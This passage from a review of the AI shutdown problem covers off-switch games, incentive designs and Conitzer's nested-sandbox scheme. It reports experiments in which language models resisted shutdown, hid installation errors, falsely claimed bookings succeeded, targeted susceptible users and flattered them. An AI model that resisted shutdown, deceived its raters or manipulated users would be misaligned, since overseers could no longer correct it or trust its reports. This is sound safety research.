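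Theorem 3 rules this out by assuming that each gap between the weights exceeds everything that later rounds could add. For that to hold, the robot must discount later rounds heavily. Nayebi limits the discount factor to one third when the smallest side-effect penalty is 1, and suggests clipping the rewards for higher discount factors. But raising the weight on low impact also forces up the three weights above it, and all four increase the value of later rounds, so keeping the weights in order lowers the limit to one eleventh.

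Within that limit, the probability of any failure in $T$ rounds is at most

$$\varepsilon\, C \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t},$$

where ε measures the errors, $C$ depends on the gaps, and γ is the discount factor. The sum grows quickly. If γ is 0.09 and $\varepsilon C$ is one in a million, the bound is 1.7 per cent for five rounds and 19 per cent for six. For seven it exceeds 100 per cent, so it says nothing. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the human's benefit compared with immediate shutdown, but this bound is never above zero, and it reaches zero only if there are no errors and every round brings the highest possible payoff.

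### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem asks for a robot that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad restates one of Thornley's theorems about why this is hard. Under six assumptions, including transitive preferences and no concern about tampering as such, a robot that can influence whether the button is pressed will prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

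Thornley's solution is a robot that may prefer one life to another only if both have the same length, where a life is everything the robot does before shutdown. It has no preference between lives of different lengths, which is not the same as being indifferent. A robot that was indifferent between a short life with two coins and a long one with six would choose the short life if a coin were added to it. A robot with no preference would still have none after the coin was added, so its preferences are incomplete.

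Suppose that leaving the button alone gives even odds of a short life with two coins and a long life with six. The robot can pay one coin to raise the chance of the long life to 90 per cent. An ordinary robot pays, because its average rises from 4 coins to 4.6. Thornley's robot compares lives of equal length, and paying leaves it with one coin fewer whether its life is short or long, so it doesn't pay. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), from Thornley's group, says only that this behaviour would "plausibly" follow. A rule about definite lives doesn't by itself settle how a robot chooses between gambles.

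The argument covers only influence that lowers the value of the robot's outcome. The chatbot would have no reason to make a sales pitch that lowers the value of a conversation from 10 to 9. If the pitch didn't change the value, the chatbot would have no preference and might make it anyway. If the pitch brought a small reward, as flattery might, the chatbot would make it, because its lives of every length would then be slightly better.

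### Training a robot to pick at random

To produce such robots, Thornley's group uses a reward that shrinks when the robot keeps choosing lives of the same length. The robot does best by varying the length at random and doing the task well whichever length comes up. The researchers measure the two parts separately. If $L$ is the length of a life, $C$ the number of coins collected, and $\pi_l^*$ the best policy for a life of length $l$, then

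$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi) = -\sum_l \Pr(L=l \mid \pi)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l \mid \pi),$$

$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi) = \sum_l \Pr(L=l \mid \pi)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C \mid L=l]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_l^*}[C \mid L=l]}.$$

With two possible lengths, neutrality is highest, at 1, when both are equally likely.

In the 2025 paper, simple programs learned to score well on both measures in small grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural networks trained on grids and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The networks scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than networks with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm.

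The researchers then gave the language models a kind of choice that hadn't appeared in training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

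Only the second row looks like a solution. A robot with the intended preferences would never give anything up to influence shutdown, but the trained Qwen model still did so about three times in ten. If it faced ten independent choices at that average rate, it would leave shutdown alone in all ten only 3 per cent of the time.

Thorstad objects that neutral robots give up too much. In one grid, a robot has two steps to collect coins and can gain three more steps by pressing a button. A conventional robot presses it and collects both coins. A neutral robot presses it half the time, and would still press it only half the time if the extra steps were worth a thousand coins. Both robots get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The loss arises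 only where the robot controls how long it runs, and there its designers want it not to care how long that is. But Thorstad is right that the loss could be large for a robot whose job includes keeping itself going, such as a probe that has to recharge.

### Moves for blocking and causing shutdown

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add shutdown to an assistance game. The human commands the robot either to shut down or to continue. The robot can keep to the status quo, block shutdown, cause it, or defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues want a robot that never blocks shutdown when she has said "shut down" and never causes it when she has said "continue". They also want its preferences about the task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown.

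The last requirement means the robot's payoff is the sum of one number for shutdown and another for the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot can then meet the other two requirements in every case only if the number for shutdown depends on the command. One way to do this is to add a bonus for obeying her command. If task payoffs lie between −10 and +10, the bonus must exceed 20, or the robot will sometimes earn more by disobeying.

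No fixed bonus is enough for every workload. It must exceed 60 with three tasks at stake, and 2,000 with 100 tasks. An infinite bonus would leave the robot unable to choose between two ways of doing the task, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic order, in which the robot compares options first by obedience, and by the task only if they tie. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of successful tasks can make up for one act of disobedience.

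They advise designers to build this ranking in, because a robot may fail to learn it from examples. If the training data leave out what the human commanded, the robot learns only whether people usually preferred shutdown, and then always blocks shutdown or always causes it.

Telling a system about this ranking has had mixed results. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the models were asked to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.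 Benavoli and colleagues point out that placing the instruction in the system prompt, which is meant to outrank the user's messages, made most models more likely to resist.

A strict ranking also handles risk badly. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, since driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown command easier to rank first because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for the consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. Honesty would raise the same problem as "do not kill", since a robot that put truth strictly first would never state as fact something it was only 90 per cent sure of, but might also say nothing whenever it wasn't certain.

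This model takes the human's command as given, which is the bigger gap for a robot that can talk. Suppose the robot could influence the command, and the task is worth 10 if the robot continues and 0 if it shuts down. Obeying "continue" and obeying "shut down" score the same on obedience, so the robot compares them by task value and gains 10 by getting the human to say "continue". Ranking obedience first stops the robot from overriding her command, but it still has a motive to influence what she commands. Another objective in the ranking has to protect against that influence, as truthfulness is meant to do in Nayebi's design.

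### Encouraging one's own shutdown

These designs all discourage a robot from causing its own shutdown. Nayebi's design gives the robot −1 for switching itself off, the same as for bypassing the human. In the original off-switch game, which has no such rule, a robot that expects its action to do harm has good reason to switch itself off.

The running example supports Thorstad's decision to drop Thornley's ban on causing shutdown. If the robot discovers that the action is worth −10 and the human is about to approve it, a warning that makes her press the switch avoids a loss of 10. Thornley's robot has no reason to give that warning, because it has no preference between being shut down now and running for longer with a bad result. If the warning took any effort, it might well keep quiet. Nayebi's robot can't switch itself off, but it can tell her the truth, and will do so if its task objective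 is correct.

The case for banning a robot from encouraging shutdown is that it may value shutdown for its own sake, and would then try to make the human block every good action. A robot that shares the human's payoff would lose by scaring her into blocking good actions. It is therefore safest to let a robot encourage shutdown when it gains only from the harm that shutdown prevents.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers deliberately making shutdown an AI system's main goal, with useful work as the fallback. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what it can do. The inner one is weak by design, and a system that breaks out of it finds a shutdown button. The outer one is as strong as possible. A system too weak to escape the inner sandbox does the useful work, while one capable enough to be dangerous gets out and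 switches itself off. For example, the developers might set up a web page that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it. A system that gained unrestricted internet access, or could talk a person into visiting the page, would use that ability to shut down.

Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The system might destroy the world to make sure it was shut down, or first create other AI systems to check that the shutdown had worked. It might delay shutdown while it arranged conditions in its favour. If it reasoned that similar systems elsewhere would act as it did, it might help them shut down in the hope that they would help it. People might also come to depend on a system that eventually manages to press its shutdown button.

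Manipulation is a particular worry because the system must communicate with people to be useful. Conitzer proposes making it easier for the system to reach the button than to manipulate anyone. For instance, solving puzzles about what other people are thinking could let the system out of the inner sandbox, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating the people it talks to.

He also sketches a proof that the method prevents dangerous systems, given four assumptions. For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set must be enough to leave the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between those two levels before building a dangerous one. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer doubts that they would stop, since they could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Each time, they would be running a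 more capable system that still aimed to be shut down but could no longer reach the button, so persuading people would be one of its few remaining ways to get shut down.

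## Experiments in which people were influenced

Most of the incentives described in earlier sections matter only if a machine can change what people decide. Psychologists have tested this with a robot that asked people not to switch it off, and AI researchers with language models trained to win people's approval.

### A robot that asked to stay on

In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week's activities with the robot and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers said they were testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's replies from a script.

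At the end, a voice over a loudspeaker told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then begged 43 of them, chosen at random, not to switch it off and said it was scared that things would stay dark. It said nothing to the other 42. The researchers also varied the earlier conversation, having the robot joke and talk about itself with about half of the participants and keep to the task with the rest.

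Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. Because the sample is small, the true rate for that first group could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to almost a half. The style of the earlier conversation did not significantly affect the decision, but it did affect how long people hesitated before trying to switch the robot off.

| Earlier conversation | Robot pleaded | Robot said nothing |
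|---|---|---|
| Personal and joking | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
| Strictly about the task | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

Overall, people hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a businesslike robot contradicted the impression people had formed, so they needed time to make sense of it. Times varied widely among people who heard the businesslike robot plead, and a few slow participants may account for much of that group's average. Delay alone can make a switch useless, because the robot may finish acting before anyone presses it. The reaching robot from an earlier section finished every movement in less than three seconds.

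Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the plea. Some gave more than one reason. Pity for the robot is weak evidence of whether the participant was better off with it running, which her decision is supposed to reveal in the off-switch game.

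The plea stopped about 28 per cent of the people who would have pressed if the robot had stayed silent. In the running example, the human wants to stop the action 40 per cent of the time. If the plea had the same effect there, the value of waiting would fall from 6 to about 4.9 for a robot that shares her payoff, because some bad actions would go ahead. It would rise from 6 to about 7.1 for a robot with a fixed goal.

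The effect could be much smaller when something is at stake. No participant was harmed by leaving the robot on, and a noisily rational human would give way less often if the consequences for her were worse. Participants also disagreed about whether the loudspeaker message was a request to switch the robot off or only permission to do so. Because the researchers wrote the plea, the experiment measures how readily people give way, not whether a robot would choose to beg.

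### When someone insists

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, studied how long people hesitate to switch off a robot after playing a cooperative game with it. According to Horstmann and colleagues, participants hesitated three times as long if the robot had made intelligent or agreeable suggestions during the game. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* adds that the catlike robot begged for its life while a scientist watched and made participants switch it off. All of them eventually did. The study didn't test the effect of the begging, but the contrast with Horstmann's results suggests that people resist a plea better when told to switch the robot off than when doing so is optional.

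Horstmann and colleagues describe another experiment that supports the same conclusion. A researcher told people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks, and urged them to continue if they wanted to stop. The participants felt uncomfortable and showed compassion, but all of them went up to the maximum shock.

An organisation could protect its operators from a robot's pleas by requiring them to shut it down in certain circumstances. The drawback is that in the off-switch game, the human's press is useful because it reflects what she knows. If she presses whenever someone tells her to, the decision passes to the person giving the order, who may know less than she does. It also isn't clear that this protection would last without a supervisor in the room.

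Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, studied how people responded when a robot asked them not to turn it off. According to the summary in *It was Tragic* (2025), people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to do as the robot asked, and people with negative attitudes were more likely to turn it off. In Horstmann's experiment, people with strongly negative attitudes took about as long to turn the robot off whether or not it had pleaded. A robot may make people uneasy without pleading, since participants in *It was Tragic* interpreted a robot's standard way of turning off in dramatically negative terms.

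Briggs and Scheutz report in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* that a robot's verbal protests and signs of distress can also lead people to behave more ethically. If a robot objected only when stopping would hurt someone, its objection would be a useful warning, like a request from Tong's warehouse robot. Nao's plea gave no such information because the experimenters had decided at random who would hear it.

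### Why approval can reward a hidden error

A language model can learn to influence people without anyone scripting it, because RLHF rewards it for producing what people prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened.

In their model, a robot's work produces a sequence of events $s$ with true value $G(s)$. The human sees only an observation of it, $o(s)$, such as a log, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid o(s))$ about what happened. She then judges the work by the value she expects it to have:

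$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s').$$

Standard RLHF assumes that the human saw everything, so it treats $G_{\text{obs}}$ as if it were $G$. The robot therefore learns to do what looks best to her.

In one of their examples, a robot has to install CUDA and can suppress the error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth +10 and skipping the installation is worth 0. The installation fails 40 per cent of the time. A failure is worth -10 if the human sees the error and -15 if she doesn't, because she discovers the problem later. If there is nothing about CUDA in the log, she thinks there is a one in four chance that the robot hid a failure and a three in four chance that it skipped the installation.

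| What the robot does | Average value as she judges it | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 4.5 | 0 |
| Skips the installation | −3.75 | 0 |

Training on the rater's judgements teaches this robot to hide errors, even though hiding them is the worse way to install CUDA. Hiding errors stops being worthwhile if she thinks a silent log means a hidden failure more than two thirds of the time. If she knew the robot's policy, she would be certain that a silent log meant a hidden failure, because this robot never skips the installation. Lang and colleagues confirm that the problem disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy, but they consider such a rater unrealistic.

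Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the robot turns on a long, detailed log that the human would rather not read. If she tends to assume that no message means the robot did nothing, the robot learns to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of an hour-long meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

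They call the first failure deceptive inflation. The robot makes the human overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and so looks better to her. In the second, overjustification, the robot makes her underestimate its work less than the best policy would, but achieves less of real value. Their Theorem 4.5 shows that, if the events fully determine what she sees, a policy that only looks best must involve at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse to her.

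1. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals her average overestimate minus her average underestimate.
2. The policy that training selects looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its gap is larger.
3. The gap can be larger only if she overestimates more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates less, which is overjustification.

A developer could try to correct for what the human can't see. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an accurate model of the human's beliefs. It then found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the human whether or not the robot had suppressed error messages. Her feedback reflected only an average over the two possibilities, so the algorithm could not learn how she valued each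 one, however much feedback she gave. In practice, a developer would also have to work out what each rater believes, though Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about this do little harm when the feedback is otherwise sufficient.

Emmons and colleagues point out that RLHF can be seen as a way to solve an assistance game. On that view, the robot hides errors because its training relies on a wrong model of how the human gives feedback, much as the cultivating robot misread a yes that it had itself caused. But developers trained the language models in the experiments below to get approval, and did not build them to be uncertain about a goal they share with the user. The results are therefore evidence about approval as a training signal, and don't show how the robot in the off-switch game would behave.

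### Evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at spotting its mistakes. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 on two tasks. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

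For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to learn a reward for the programming task. Their evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

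They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the models' answers were correct, with bonuses for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
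|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the evaluators weren't being lazy. The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed 27 per cent of the full test set, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's, yet only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote. Many readers didn't notice they were being misled,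 like the volunteers who balanced a pendulum with a robot that misled them, and they accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence than before.

If people become worse at judging a robot's work, the robot also has less reason to defer to them. In the running example, acting at once is worth 2 to a robot that shares the human's payoff. If the human errs as often as the programmers did before training, waiting for her decision is worth 2.9, so the robot asks her first. If she errs as often as they did after training, waiting is worth only 1.4, so the robot acts without asking.

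Ordinary training probably would not have produced these models, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

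Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full passages and a newer model. This time, training raised both the reward and accuracy, which went from 49 to 72 per cent. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result may also have depended on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't repeat that experiment.

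In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say many companies also shorten texts during training. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people often don't have time to check an answer against a long document.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and their criticism doesn't undermine its finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. But a model that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by sounding right. Once the model could read the passage, answering correctly became the easier way to win approval. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Training on approval is therefore most dangerous for tasks that the model can't yet do and people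 can't easily check.

### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on a thumbs up or down from users, played by other language models, instead of ratings from paid evaluators. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and almost always behaved properly at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

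One setting closely resembles Lang's theory. The model tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the user might not want to make the trip.

In another setting, users talked about harmful habits. A few liked being encouraged in them, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their background and encouraged only them. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each answer scores +1 if the user likes it and −1 if she doesn't. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.96, and encouraging everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users averages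 1, which is just 0.04 more than giving everyone sound advice, but the reward includes no penalty to offset that gain.

A paid evaluator is harder to target in this way because the model usually has no information about the person judging its answer. The more information an assistant has stored about its user, the more easily it can predict what will please them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, making up as much as three quarters of it. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but the models did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so they looked safer than they were. The researchers then had another model remove training conversations it judged harmful. The booking model stopped falsely claiming success and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Soares and colleagues'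 objection to penalties for deception predicts this kind of result, because the filter removed one way of winning approval but not the reason for seeking it.

The experiment involved no real users, because recruiting them would have been expensive and exposing vulnerable people to these models would have raised ethical problems. Williams and colleagues cited Wen's study as evidence that real people can be misled in similar ways, but that evidence is now weaker. Micah Carroll, who co-led the work with Williams, is among the critics of Wen's study. He and his co-authors still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in commercial systems.

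Most conversations were also short, with one or two replies from the model. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was too unstable for harmful behaviour to increase much. These experiments therefore don't test the prediction that a system which plans further ahead has more to gain from changing people.

### Newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It reports that sycophancy scores rose after post-training for all the smaller models and fell for the largest.

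| Models | Score before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.50 and 0.68 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.29 and 0.33 |
| Tülu-3, Meta-Instruct and Hermes-3, 8 billion | 0.06 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| Tülu-3, Meta-Instruct and Hermes-3, 70 billion | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.16 |

On a second version of the score, the 32-billion-parameter models' results stayed level or rose slightly. So post-training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, even if human approval rewards flattery. But post-training usually combines several methods, so these figures don't isolate the effect of human approval.

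Developers can also increase sycophancy while aiming for something else. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models for warmth makes them more sycophantic. This result resembles Carey and Everitt's example of a chatbot that flatters users because its developers rewarded friendliness.

Sycophantic AI may make people's attitudes more extreme and increase overconfidence, according to a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which examines how users evaluate such AI in everyday tasks. An overconfident user might be slower to stop an assistant that agrees with her, but a change in attitudes doesn't show that this decision would change.

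A direct test of the off-switch models would have to give a person a real reason to stop a system and let the system choose what to tell her before she decides. Horstmann's participants could switch the robot off, but the researchers chose what it said. Wen's evaluators read arguments that a model had learned to make and had nothing to switch off. Tests of whether models accept shutdown deliver the request automatically, so the model has nobody to persuade. In one set of these tests, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found overall non-compliance of between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent in three settings.
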